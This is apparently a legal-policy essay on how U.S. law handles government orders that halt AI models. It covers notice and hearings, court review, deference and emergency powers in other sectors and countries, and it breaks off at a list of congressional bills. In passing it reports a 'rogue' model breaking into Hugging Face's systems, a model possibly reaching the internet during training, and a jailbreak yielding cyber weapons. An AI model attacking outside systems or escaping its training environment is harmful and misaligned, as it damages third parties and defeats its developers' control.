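For twenty-five years, the D.C. Circuit has rejected the argument, often made by government lawyers, that national security is reason enough to act without notice. In a 2001 case, the Secretary of State had labelled the National Council of Resistance of Iran and the People's Mojahedin a single foreign terrorist organisation, which blocked them from holding American bank accounts. The groups learned what evidence she had used only after she had decided.

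The D.C. Circuit considered what procedure the organisations should get separately from when they should get it. National security clearly affected the procedure, since the government did not have to reveal classified evidence, but it did not obviously affect the timing. The judges drafted a sample notice telling an organisation that the Secretary was considering the label and inviting it to respond, and said they could not see how sending one would harm foreign policy. They required the Secretary to give notice, share the unclassified evidence and accept at least a written reply before deciding, unless she could show a "particularized need" to wait until afterwards.

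The Secretary had pointed out that the law already made her consult two other cabinet members and notify congressional leaders. The judges replied that telling other parts of the government is no substitute for telling the organisation itself. Many of the safeguards on emergency orders also involve only other parts of the government. TSA's oversight board and the congressional notices in the supply chain laws may improve a decision, but neither gives the company a chance to answer.

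In *Ralls*, the company met officials, gave a presentation and answered their questions. The D.C. Circuit still found a due process violation because Ralls never saw the unclassified evidence and so could not address the government's concerns. An AI developer may therefore be denied due process even after hours of phone calls with the White House if it never sees the unclassified evidence behind the order.

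The newest of these rulings is *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), which the D.C. Circuit issued on 18 August. The Pentagon first listed Hesai in January 2024. After Hesai sued, the Pentagon cancelled the listing that October and immediately relisted the company, with new reasons and evidence that it had not shown Hesai beforehand.

The Pentagon argued that a company with advance notice might hide its links to the Chinese government, for example by moving assets into new companies. The judges accepted that such a risk could justify delaying notice, but said the Pentagon had not explained why it applied to Hesai. Hesai was a publicly traded company that had been on the list for months, so it already had reason to hide its links.

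The Pentagon also said that notice would have made no difference, because Hesai had identified no evidence that might have changed the decision. Garcia rejected this argument too. An agency that skips a required procedure entirely cannot call the error harmless if there is any uncertainty about its effect, and Hesai could not reasonably prepare a reply to evidence it had not seen. A halted developer would therefore not have to prove that its reply would have succeeded.

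But the judges sent the matter back to the Pentagon to follow the proper procedure and left Hesai on the list in the meantime. They had done the same with the two Iranian organisations in 2001. A developer could win a similar case and find its model still offline, because the right to be heard does not include a right to keep operating. For a company losing customers every day, such a ruling would be worth much less than a few hours' notice at the start.

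### Classified evidence

The government can keep classified evidence from the company and its lawyers and show it only to the judge. In the 2001 case, the judges read the classified record and used it in deciding that the Council had enough connection to the United States to claim constitutional rights. Congress has expressly allowed this practice for the Pentagon's list since 2024.

Having a judge check the government's evidence is a poor substitute for letting the company reply to it. A judge may be able to tell whether a document supports what the government says, but probably can't tell whether a technical claim about a model is correct. The company could often check the claim in an afternoon.

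Secrecy also carries some risk for the government. In the DJI case, the Pentagon blacked out its entire explanation of how DJI contributed to China's defence industry. The district judge upheld that finding on the public record alone, without looking at the secret version. The appeals court rejected DJI's other arguments but agreed that the judge had been wrong to find enough support in the public record, and it sent the case back.

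In a dispute over a jailbreak, officials could usually separate the technical evidence from the secrets. The developer needs to see the prompts, the model's answers and the version tested, but it does not need to know who reported the problem or how an intelligence agency learned that a foreign government was interested. Giving a working jailbreak privately to the company that has to fix it avoids the danger of publishing it. If some of the technical evidence were classified, officials could show it to any of the developer's employees who had security clearances.

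### Comparing a day's delay with a mistaken halt

Suppose that officials receive a report that a model is dangerous. They can halt it now, or give the developer 24 hours to reply. The following figures are invented to show how the comparison works:

- If the danger is real, the model causes $200 million of harm for each day it keeps running.
- A halt costs the developer and its customers $20 million a day.
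- If the danger is not real, there is a 50% chance that the developer's reply convinces officials of this and prevents the halt.

Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, and *L* the number of days a mistaken halt would last. In millions of dollars, waiting causes an expected harm of 200*p* and avoids an expected cost of 0.5 × 20 × *L* × (1 − *p*), or 10*L*(1 − *p*). Waiting is better when 10*L*(1 − *p*) is greater than 200*p*.

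| Chance the danger is real | Expected harm from waiting | Cost avoided, 1-day halt | Cost avoided, 7-day halt | Cost avoided, 18-day halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2 million | $9.9 million | $69.3 million | $178.2 million |
| 10% | $20 million | $9 million | $63 million | $162 million |
| 50% | $100 million | $5 million | $35 million | $90 million |
| 90% | $180 million | $1 million | $7 million | $18 million |

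At a 1% chance of danger, officials should wait for the reply in every case. At 50% or more, they should halt the model immediately. At 10%, the decision depends on how long a mistake would last. They should act first if they would correct it within a day, but wait if correcting it would take a week.

More generally, acting before a hearing makes sense once the chance of danger exceeds about 5% for a one-day halt, 26% for a seven-day halt and 47% for an eighteen-day halt, the length of Commerce's controls. A government that can review a halt quickly therefore needs less evidence to start one. The Supreme Court likewise relied on a prompt later hearing in *Hodel*. Officials who cannot say when a halt will end have a weaker case for skipping notice.

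Shorter notice may be better than either a full day's notice or none. Suppose officials allow only two hours, which halves the chance of a convincing reply to 25%. At a 10% chance of danger, the expected harm from waiting falls to about $1.7 million, while the expected cost avoided is $4.5 million even for a one-day halt. Two hours' notice is then worth giving, even where a full day's notice was not.

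The arithmetic is incomplete. Officials will not know the probability of danger, and the people who estimate it may be biased. The $200 million is an average, which could include a small chance of a catastrophe. If the figure were $2 billion, waiting a day at a 1% chance of danger would cost $20 million in expected harm, enough to justify ordering the halt first if a mistaken halt would last only a day. A developer might also persuade officials to leave a dangerous model running, or use the notice to evade the order. Officials often have an option between doing nothing and a complete halt, such as blocking one feature while they wait.

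It also assumes that mistaken orders are accidents, but some may come from officials who want to punish a company or gain an advantage in a negotiation. Notice makes this harder because officials must write down their evidence and show it to the company, which helps even when the company's reply doesn't change the decision. This is partly why no court would decide a due process case by adding up dollars.

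### What a few hours' notice can reveal

The least certain figure in the example is the chance that a reply exposes a mistake. The best evidence that this chance can be high is the Pentagon's mistaken fear that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company could readily have corrected this mistake. Secrecy does not explain why the government gave no notice, because it later filed its whole record on the court's public docket.

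That mistake concerned a simple fact about how the system worked, which the developer knew. Other mistakes take longer to find. A few hours' notice might not have helped CISA narrow its first SolarWinds order, because investigators were still working out which versions contained the malicious code.

A developer can also be wrong about its own model, as OpenAI was in September 2026 about whether its model could reach the internet during training. If officials had given the company two hours to answer a report of the problem, it might have sincerely told them that the report was false. A quick reply should therefore change officials' minds only if it includes evidence they can check, such as logs, test results or a demonstration.

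The objection that harm may occur during the notice period is strongest when a model acts by itself, because even brief notice could allow serious harm if thousands of agents are attacking something. With a jailbreak, the danger depends on how many people know about it and how fast it is spreading. Fable 5 had been public for about three days when Commerce sent its letter. Six hours' notice would have added less than a tenth to that time, though those hours could have mattered more if the jailbreak was just becoming known.

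### Three kinds of dispute

The government has the best case for acting before a hearing when a model is actively attacking outside systems, as happened to Hugging Face in July 2026. Every hour may bring more damage, and the victims' records can show that the attack is real. *North American Cold Storage* and *Hodel* both support an immediate order here. Officials will usually have to call the developer to stop the model, and they can ask for the company's account on the same call. But the emergency may be over once the attack stops. If officials want to keep the model offline for another month, they have time to share their evidence and read a reply.

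A disputed report of a jailbreak is a harder case. If the method is public and produces working cyber weapons, officials can reasonably argue that they cannot wait. In June 2026 the method was apparently not public, and the verbal evidence that Anthropic said it received was probably not enough under *Ralls* and *Hesai*. Commerce should at least have handed over the unclassified evidence and allowed a few hours for a written reply, unless it could show why even that was dangerous. Commerce could reply that it had classified evidence of an urgent threat, and a judge who saw such evidence might well agree.

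A dispute over contract terms rarely justifies acting without notice. The Pentagon and Anthropic had been negotiating for months, and Hegseth chose the deadline himself. The two courts that ruled on the exclusions disagreed, however, about whether notice could come afterwards. Even Kaspersky could reply before agencies had to start removing its software. An agency that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from another company, and it generally owes the supplier no hearing, because it has neither labelled the supplier a threat nor barred it from competing for other work.

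## Court review: where a challenge goes, how long it takes and how much courts defer

A developer that gets no hearing before a halt order will want a judge to review the order soon afterwards. The statute the government used mostly determines which court the developer can go to and what it has to prove there.

### The routes into court

| Order | Court | Who can sue, and when | What the challenger must show |
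|---|---|---|---|
| TSA security directive | The D.C. Circuit, or the challenger's home appeals court | Anyone with a "substantial interest", within 60 days | A legal error, or findings that lack substantial evidence |
| Exclusion under section 4713 | The D.C. Circuit only | A party that the agency notified, within 60 days | An unlawful, unreasonable or unsupported decision |
| CISA directive, or sanctions under emergency economic powers | A federal district court | Anyone with standing, usually within six years | Much the same errors, under the Administrative Procedure Act |
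| Export control order | A federal district court | Anyone with standing, usually within six years | A breach of the Constitution, or of a clear and mandatory limit in the statute |

Section 46110 of Title 49, *Judicial review*, gives companies a fairly generous route for challenging TSA orders. The appeals court can uphold, amend or cancel any part of an order, and only the Supreme Court can review its decision. The court normally considers only objections the company already raised with the agency, unless the company had a reasonable ground for not raising them. A company should have that ground if TSA issued the directive without inviting comments. But a company can't go to a district court instead by making a constitutional claim. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal of a Fourth Amendment challenge to TSA's procedures because the challengers had filed it in a district court.

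The U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts* allows companies to challenge Section 4713 exclusions only in the D.C. Circuit, with an exception for ordinary contract disputes. The court can consider constitutional claims, missing procedures and the weight of the evidence, so its review is fairly full.

Export controls are unusual because Congress took away ordinary court review when it passed a permanent export control statute in 2018. Before then, Commerce often had to rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act because the earlier export control statute had lapsed. The emergency act doesn't mention court review, so the D.C. Circuit applied ordinary review in 2010.

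### What survives when Congress bars ordinary review

The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), section 4821, exempts Commerce's export control work from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on public comment and court review, with two narrow exceptions. Companies can still bring constitutional claims, including the due process claims that Anthropic could have made in June. They can also argue that Commerce acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond its legal powers, but this is much harder to win than an ordinary claim that the agency misread the law.

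The Commerce Department accused FedEx of helping customers send goods abroad without licences, and held that a courier could be liable even if it did so unknowingly. FedEx sued over that interpretation and lost. Millett (2022), in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce*, wrote for the D.C. Circuit that routine errors of law or fact are not enough and that a challenger must show the agency "plainly and openly crossed a congressionally drawn line in the sand".

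Eleven days later the same court applied this test to a spinning mill in Xinjiang, which Commerce had blacklisted over forced labour. The statute's instruction for compiling the blacklist mentions weapons, terrorism, hostile military programmes and critical infrastructure, but not human rights. Katsas (2022), in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, nonetheless ruled for Commerce, because another clause lets the department take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the statute. He repeated an earlier description of *ultra vires* claims as a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. The Supreme Court quoted the phrase in a 2025 nuclear waste case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Hints Nuclear Regulatory Body Can Issue Licenses*. Farah (2025), in *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions*, reported that at least two legal experts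 thought the decision might narrow these claims further.

A company challenging the Fable 5 order would probably have done better with a procedural argument than with the best argument on the merits, which was that answering a prompt isn't an export. The merits argument relied on Commerce's three advisory opinions. But Katsas doubted that an agency acts *ultra vires* even when it breaks its own regulations, and an advisory opinion carries less weight than a regulation. He also refused to draw any conclusion from a pending bill, so the Remote Access Security Act would have helped very little. The procedural argument comes from four members of Congress, who asked whether Commerce had skipped consultation and public notice. If they read the statute correctly, Commerce would have disobeyed a specific command.

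### Temporary relief

Most companies under a halt order can't wait for a final judgment, so they ask for a stay or a preliminary injunction. Courts use nearly the same test for both. The company must show that it will probably win and that it will suffer irreparable harm. The judge then weighs that harm against the harm to the other side and considers the public interest. These last two factors merge when the other side is the government.

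TSA's statute lets a court suspend an order for "good cause". The statute for section 4713 exclusions doesn't mention suspension, and in Anthropic's case the government suggested that the court had no power to grant one. The D.C. Circuit refused the suspension on other grounds, so it left that question open.

That refusal, on 8 April, shows how weighing the harms can decide the matter early. The judges said that the case raised "novel and difficult questions" and that they had found almost no precedent. They answered none of those questions, because they thought the balance of harms favoured the Pentagon. They treated Anthropic's constitutional injuries as mainly financial, because a hearing was valuable to the company as something that might save contracts, and there was no sign that the Pentagon had frightened it into silence. The lost money still counted as irreparable harm, since Anthropic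 could not recover it even if it won.

The judges also used the company's own statements against it. Amodei had said publicly that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, and had told staff that Anthropic's app had risen to second place in the app store. This is awkward for any company under a halt order, which has to reassure customers and investors while telling a court that its losses are severe.

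Halting a public model would give both sides stronger arguments about harm. The losses would be larger and would also fall on customers, so a judge could hardly call them a "contained" risk to one company. Those customers would still want the product, whereas the April order concerned a military that no longer wanted to deal with a supplier. But the government would be describing a danger to the public, perhaps with classified evidence. A judge who wrongly lifted the halt might share the blame for an attack, while the harm from wrongly leaving it in place would be financial. I expect most judges would leave it in place for the first few weeks unless the evidence looked poor or the official's motives looked bad.

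Judge Lin's injunction in San Francisco is the main evidence to the contrary, though it was easier to grant because the Pentagon could still stop using Claude. A judge reviewing a halt order could similarly grant partial relief, for example by restoring a model for ordinary users while leaving its most dangerous functions switched off.

### Orders that end before a ruling

Judge Lin took seventeen days to issue an injunction. If Anthropic had sued over the export order on the first evening and a judge had taken as long, the injunction would have come one day before Commerce withdrew the controls. The D.C. Circuit took twenty-eight days to deny Anthropic's emergency motion in the other case, including sixteen days after it received the last scheduled written argument.

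Final rulings take much longer. Lin took 171 days and the D.C. Circuit took 200, even though both moved quickly. The railways waited about fifteen months. The Xinjiang mill got its appeal ruling almost exactly two years after Commerce blacklisted it, and that ruling concerned only a preliminary injunction.

Courts can move faster. A district judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, usually for up to fourteen days. No other form of relief matches the speed of a halt. In 1971, when the Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, the case went from the first restraining order to a Supreme Court decision in fifteen days.

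A federal court normally has to dismiss a challenge as moot once the order has ended, because there is no longer a live dispute. One exception covers disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The order must have been too short to litigate fully, and the same challenger must reasonably expect to face it again. An eighteen-day order easily meets the time requirement, since the Supreme Court held in *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016) that two years was too short.

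Under the other exception, a defendant that stops voluntarily, such as the government, has to show that it can't reasonably be expected to start again. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), officials had taken an American off the No Fly List and declared that they would not put him back on it based on what they currently knew. The Supreme Court unanimously let his case continue. Lutnick, by contrast, expressly kept the right to reimpose the controls, so Anthropic would have had a good argument on 1 July that a lawsuit could still proceed. Legion, which had sued as a customer, might have had one too, but it dropped its case.

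A ruling at that stage would have clarified for Commerce and every other developer whether the next letter was lawful, but it would not have restored lost sales. That clarity would have been valuable, though mostly to companies other than the one paying for the case.

### Whether customers can sue

A customer needs standing to sue, as any challenger does, and Kaspersky lacked it. The government seems to have had only a weak argument that Anthropic, rather than the letter, caused Legion's injury. The letter didn't require the company to cut off Americans, but the Supreme Court accepted in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) that people can sue over the predictable effect of government action on someone else's decisions, and officials could easily have predicted that Anthropic would cut off everyone. Legion also had Canadian developers, whom the letter covered directly.

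Whether a customer can challenge a halt order may depend more on the wording of the review statute than on the size of the customer's loss. TSA's statute allows a challenge from a person with a "substantial interest", which is broad enough to include many customers. Section 4713 allows a petition only from a party that the agency notified. In the nuclear waste case, the Supreme Court held, 6 to 3, that people who had not been parties to the licensing proceeding could not challenge the licence (SCOTUSblog, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*). A halt order usually has no proceeding for a customer to join, so a statute that allowed only parties to sue would leave the developer as the only possible challenger.

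### Why developers may not sue

The developer may not want to go to court, as Anthropic's choice to negotiate in June suggests. Even while suing the Pentagon in April, the company told Fox News that its focus was on "working productively with the government". FedEx settled with Commerce twice, paying $370,000 and then $500,000, and both times gave up its right to challenge the settlement in court. When it later sued, it challenged Commerce's general interpretation instead. A company that depends on an agency for licences will often pay or comply even when it thinks the agency is wrong.

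This probably distorts the case law. Several of the leading rulings on security orders involve Chinese- or Russian-owned companies, such as Ralls, Hesai and Kaspersky, which had little goodwill in Washington to lose. American developers with stronger cases may have settled.

Secrecy discourages lawsuits more directly. Customers could not read the terms of Commerce's June letter until Bloomberg published it on 16 June, four days after the shutdown, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. In a section 4713 case, the court may never release classified or other protected material to the company. The older military statute, section 3252, goes further. If the Pentagon limits disclosure of its decision, the statute bars any federal court from reviewing actions taken "under such authority". Lawfare argued that this bar might cover only the decision to limit disclosure, and that Anthropic had other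 ways to bring a challenge. Lin did review the designation, but the government could still invoke the clause to defend a future one.

Informal requests are even harder to challenge. When officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, they issued no order that a court could overturn. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) similarly criticizes the June executive order on AI for relying on broad executive discretion and trying to avoid judicial accountability. A company could claim that a request was really a threat, but it would have to be willing to litigate.

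### Deference on facts and on law

Judges defer heavily to officials on security facts. TSA's findings are conclusive if "substantial evidence" supports them, meaning evidence that a reasonable person could accept, even if the judge would have reached a different conclusion. A finding that a jailbreak could help a foreign intelligence service would probably meet this standard if the file contained a working demonstration and an explanation of how a spy would use it, but probably not if it contained only a note that someone had called with concerns.

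For forty years, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright*. At first sight, this greatly helps a developer who argues that "export" doesn't cover a chatbot's answer.

*Loper Bright* may not help challengers much, for two reasons. First, Congress can still give an agency discretion, and a court then checks only that the agency stayed within it. TSA's statute gives such discretion by making the power depend on what the Administrator "determines". Second, *Loper Bright* relied on section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act, and Congress exempted export controls from that section. In its 2022 cases, the D.C. Circuit added an extra layer of deference for statutes on foreign policy and national security. That extra layer may not survive *Loper Bright*, which was decided later. But the demanding *ultra vires*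 test comes from a 1958 Supreme Court case and doesn't depend on the deference that *Loper Bright* ended.

Moloney (2025) raised the opposite concern, that a "rollback of agency power" would hurt agencies that rely on broad terms like "national security". Moloney also conceded that Commerce's blacklisting decisions often lack transparency and face limited court review. For halt orders issued under export law, the limited review looks like the more serious problem.

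Just Security proposed a sensible distinction after the Anthropic orders. Courts should defer heavily when the government decides which tools to use in its own military systems. They should review more closely when it imposes a legal sanction, such as pressuring other companies not to deal with a supplier, and should ask whether the sanction fits the risk that the statute addresses. An order that stops a developer from serving the public falls into the second category. In practice, judges disagree about how much to defer, even in the same case. At the argument in May, Judge Henderson called the Pentagon's designation "a spectacular overreach", while Judge Rao seemed reluctant to second-guess the department at all, according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*.

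Some people think courts already interfere too much. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, wrote for the America First Policy Institute that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. He agreed with her that invoking "national security" can't end judicial review. The broader version of this argument is that judges don't understand AI models, see only a small part of the intelligence, and can't undo an attack that happens after they lift a halt. If so, a mistaken halt does less harm than mistakenly lifting one, and courts should leave the decision to officials who answer to an elected president.

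I find this persuasive for the first day or two of an emergency and much less so afterwards. Judges without engineering training can still question engineers. In its April order, the D.C. Circuit told both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models after delivering them to the Pentagon. This was the most important technical question in the dispute, and officials had got it wrong. The argument that errors do little harm also assumes that the official is trying to prevent an attack, and courts exist partly to check that.

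### Major questions and the tariff ruling

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. The Supreme Court first named the doctrine in a majority opinion in 2022, when it rejected a plan to change how the country generates electricity. Mark and Scher conclude that, under the doctrine, an agency will need new legislation before it can run an approval system for AI models.

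On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to emergency powers. President Trump had imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president "regulate" imports during a declared emergency. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Court held by 6 to 3 that the power to regulate imports doesn't include the power to impose tariffs. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The dissenters argued, among other things, that the doctrine has no place in foreign affairs.

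The ruling helps a developer because it shows that an emergency doesn't broaden the powers a statute grants, and that most of the justices will rule against a president on that ground even on a subject he cares about. Judges would also be suspicious because Commerce relied in June on an unused power, against its own published advice.

The tariffs, though, applied to imports from most of the world, while the June order named two products of one company. Congress also wrote the export statute in 2018 with new technologies in mind, so Commerce's use of it on one would surprise a court less. The legal tests also place the burden on different sides. The major questions doctrine requires the government to show clear permission, while an *ultra vires* claim requires the challenger to show a clear prohibition. If the statute is vague, the side that must show clarity loses. No court has settled which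 test would prevail in an export case, and the answer might well decide the outcome.

The tariff case also shows how slow court review can be. The government began collecting the tariffs in February 2025 and kept collecting them during the lawsuits, even after lower courts ruled against it. The importers won about a year after the first payments.

### The free-speech objection

Free-speech claims matter more here than their strength might suggest, because section 4821 doesn't bar constitutional claims. Lawyers who can't argue that Commerce misread the statute will argue instead that Commerce censored speech.

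The leading precedent on software is from the 1990s, when the government told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program. A district court held that his source code was speech and that the licence rule was a prior restraint, meaning a restriction imposed before anyone has spoken. An appeals panel agreed about source code but not about object code, the version that computers run. The appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the panel's decision is not binding.

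Mark and Scher reason from this that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. That seems right to me, because weights are even less readable than object code and people use them to perform tasks rather than to communicate. The model's output is a better candidate for protection. On their analysis, a model has no speech rights, but people who use it to write do, as they would with any other tool. A halt takes the tool away from all of them, including novelists and students who have nothing to do with hacking.

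*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) gives the government a strong answer to a free-speech challenge. Congress had told the Chinese owner of TikTok, which about 170 million Americans used, to sell the app or see it banned. The Supreme Court assumed that the law affected free speech but unanimously upheld it, because its purpose was to stop a foreign government from collecting data, not to suppress anyone's views. Courts could treat an order aimed at a model's ability to break into computers the same way. The order would still have to avoid restricting much more speech than necessary, and switching off a whole general-purpose model over one jailbreak is hard to defend under that test. An order issued because officials disliked the developer's opinions would fail for a different reason, as the San Francisco judgment shows.

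If a court treated a halt as a prior restraint, the timetable would change. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court said that a film censor must go to court and prove the case, that the censor may hold up the film only briefly before a judge rules, and that the ruling must come promptly. In 1971 the Court applied these rules to customs officers who seized obscene pictures, giving them fourteen days to start proceedings and the trial court sixty days to finish. Mark and Scher think that a licensing system for AI models could satisfy such rules, but that secrecy rules for AI research would face a much harder test, under which the government must prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

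The Court has not required these deadlines for permit systems that apply regardless of what people say, such as rules for booking a public park, but it does require standards that limit the official's discretion and that a court can enforce. The June order would probably have failed either test, since Commerce had no published standard and no duty to go before a judge. The challenger's difficulty would be persuading the court that these cases apply to a halted AI model at all.

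## Designing an emergency power for AI

Congress could settle many of these disputes by specifying in law when officials may halt an AI system and how the halt ends. It has written similar laws for pipelines, aircraft and trains, which the Department of Transportation can stop without a prior hearing. These powers are closer to an AI halt order than TSA's or CISA's are, because they let officials stop private companies from running something.

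### Shutdown orders for pipelines, aircraft and railways

Under the U.S. Code's *Pipeline facilities hazardous to life and property* (2018), the department can issue a corrective action order to the operator of a dangerous pipeline. Since 2016, another section has also let it issue emergency orders to many pipeline operators at once. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a similar power over aviation, and the U.S. Code's *Emergency authority* covers railways.

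| Order | Required finding | Scope | Hearing | Route to restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline corrective action order | Running the pipeline is or would be hazardous to life, property or the environment | One operator's facility | Before the order, or soon afterwards if delay would probably cause serious harm | The agency ends the order once the hazard is gone |
| Pipeline emergency order | An unsafe condition or practice is an imminent hazard | Many operators, but only as far as the hazard requires | Afterwards, with a decision due 30 days after a petition | The order must explain how to obtain relief |
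| Aviation emergency order | An air safety emergency requires immediate action | Whatever meets the emergency | No fixed date, but the agency must begin a proceeding immediately | The agency rescinds the order |
| Railway emergency order | An unsafe condition or practice creates an emergency that could kill or injure people | Whatever restrictions the emergency requires | Afterwards | The order must set standards and procedures for relief |

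The pipeline rules have the most useful detail for drafting an AI law. They define an "imminent hazard" as a substantial likelihood that serious harm may occur before a formal proceeding could finish. Officials can therefore skip ordinary procedure only when it would be too slow, whereas TSA's statute lets the agency decide what counts as an emergency. Before issuing an emergency order, officials must consider its effects on the economy and on customers. They must also explain in writing why a corrective action order would not be enough.

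*Pipeline Safety Enforcement and Regulatory Procedures*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), sets deadlines for reviewing orders to pipeline operators. An operator that receives a corrective action order should get a hearing within 15 days of asking. An operator that challenges an emergency order can have a formal hearing, where the agency must prove its case on the balance of the evidence. The judge reports within 25 days of the operator's petition, and the order lapses if the agency hasn't decided within 30.

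However, a large exception lets the agency head who issued the order keep it in force by determining in writing that the hazard still exists. An order that nobody challenges has no expiry date. After a year, the agency must reassess the hazard and either rescind the order or begin an ordinary rulemaking. TSA's experience suggests that a deadline for finishing the rule would be more useful than a duty to begin one.

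### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA's grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is a good comparison for an order to halt AI because it stopped every copy of a widely used product. Two 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killed 346 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March. Until then it had defended the plane's safety while regulators in dozens of countries grounded it, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019).

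The FAA did not yet know what had caused the crashes. Its *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) cited new evidence from the wreckage and improved satellite data on the flight path, which indicated "some similarities" between the accidents and a possible shared cause. This was weak evidence about the cause but very strong evidence that something was wrong. Officials who want to halt an AI model will often be in the opposite position, able to explain in detail how it might do harm but not yet able to point to any harm it has done.

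The order was broad, but the FAA let planes already in the air finish their flights and allowed airlines to get permits to fly empty planes to storage or for repairs and testing. An AI order could similarly let the developer and outside testers keep running a halted model to fix it. Commerce's June letter made no such exception.

The grounding lasted 616 days. The statute required the FAA to begin a proceeding immediately, but the agency did not publish its proposed repairs for comment until August 2020, almost 17 months after the order. *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (FAA, 2020) rescinded the order that November. Existing American planes needed the repairs before they could fly, new planes had to match a revised design, and airlines had to complete new pilot training. Foreign planes could also return, but the FAA said it would restrict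 those whose home regulators did not require equally safe changes.

The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX without consulting the public because there was no time, but it did consult the public on the repairs. That approach would suit AI too, with an immediate halt followed by public consultation on the fixes. A halt as long as the MAX's twenty months would badly hurt an AI developer, though, because its product might be obsolete by the time it returned to service.

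### An order that covered too much

In February 1979 the Federal Railroad Administration limited Louisville and Nashville trains carrying hazardous materials to 30 miles per hour on all 10,600 miles of the railway's track. The railway had a very poor safety record. It said the order cost it several million dollars and drove away customers.

A district judge struck the order down that June, and the D.C. Circuit refused to reinstate it in *Louisville and Nashville Railroad Company v. Sullivan* (1980). The statute then covered only a "facility or piece of equipment" in unsafe condition. The agency had treated the whole network as one unsafe facility, but defective track had not caused 7 of the 18 accidents it cited. The agency also had not told the railway how to get the restrictions lifted.

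The agency's lawyer weakened its case further by admitting that even perfect track might stay under restriction until the railway improved its training and staff discipline. The judges objected to officials holding trains "hostage" to demands unrelated to the condition of the track. Congress has since widened the power to cover unsafe practices, which might well include inadequate training, but an order must now say how to obtain relief from it.

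Both problems arose again in June 2026. The terms for lifting the export controls were vague, and officials obtained promises about future models.

### Powers in Europe, Britain and Australia

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models since August 2026. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and can make the developer's promises legally binding. This arrangement is much like the bargain Anthropic struck with Commerce, except that a published law provides for it. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 90*, a panel of scientists can start the process by alerting the Commission to a model it suspects of posing a concrete risk.

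*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission act faster when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests. The Commission can then order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only prima facie evidence that the developer has broken the AI Act, meaning evidence that is sufficient unless someone rebuts it. The power may therefore be useless against a dangerous model whose developer has complied with the Act.

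The article that creates this power sets no expiry date and no deadline for hearing the developer. Developers get at least 21 days to reply to the Commission's findings at a later stage, if they face a fine. That period was 14 days in the draft described in Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. According to a recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, developers also have the rights in the EU's general law on product safety checks. That law normally gives a company ten working days to be heard or, in urgent cases, a prompt hearing afterwards.

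The interim power's legal basis may also be weak. The Commission created the power in a procedural regulation, relying on two articles of the AI Act on evaluations and fines. A developer could argue that a power to keep a product off the market needs a clearer basis, much as Anthropic's supporters argued about export law.

Britain and Australia can give orders to infrastructure companies. Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act lets the responsible minister authorise a direction to a company during a serious incident. The minister must be satisfied that the company is unwilling or unable to respond properly, and that the direction is necessary, proportionate and technically feasible. An authorisation lasts at most 20 days. The Act covers some data centres, so it might apply to the computers that run a model.

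Britain's Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 is narrower. It lets ministers restrict telecoms companies' use of equipment from suppliers they consider a security risk. In October 2022 ministers ordered 35 companies to remove Huawei's equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027. With its five-year deadline, the order addresses long-term dependence on a supplier rather than an emergency.

### Bills in Congress

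The closest American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill's measures include moving operations that depend on the AI to a backup system or an earlier version. That would have helped in June, when Commerce's order left customers to find replacements themselves.

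Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reported that a company could ask for reconsideration of an order within 48 hours but would have to obey it in the meantime. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and records. General violations would cost up to $2 million a day, and the Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* put the maximum at $20 million per violation.

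The bill excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware noted that a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in, the event that prompted the bill, would therefore probably not trigger the power. The exclusion makes sense because developers might test less if a bad result could lead to a shutdown. But it should stop applying once a model gets into somebody else's computers.

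Other bills would do different things:

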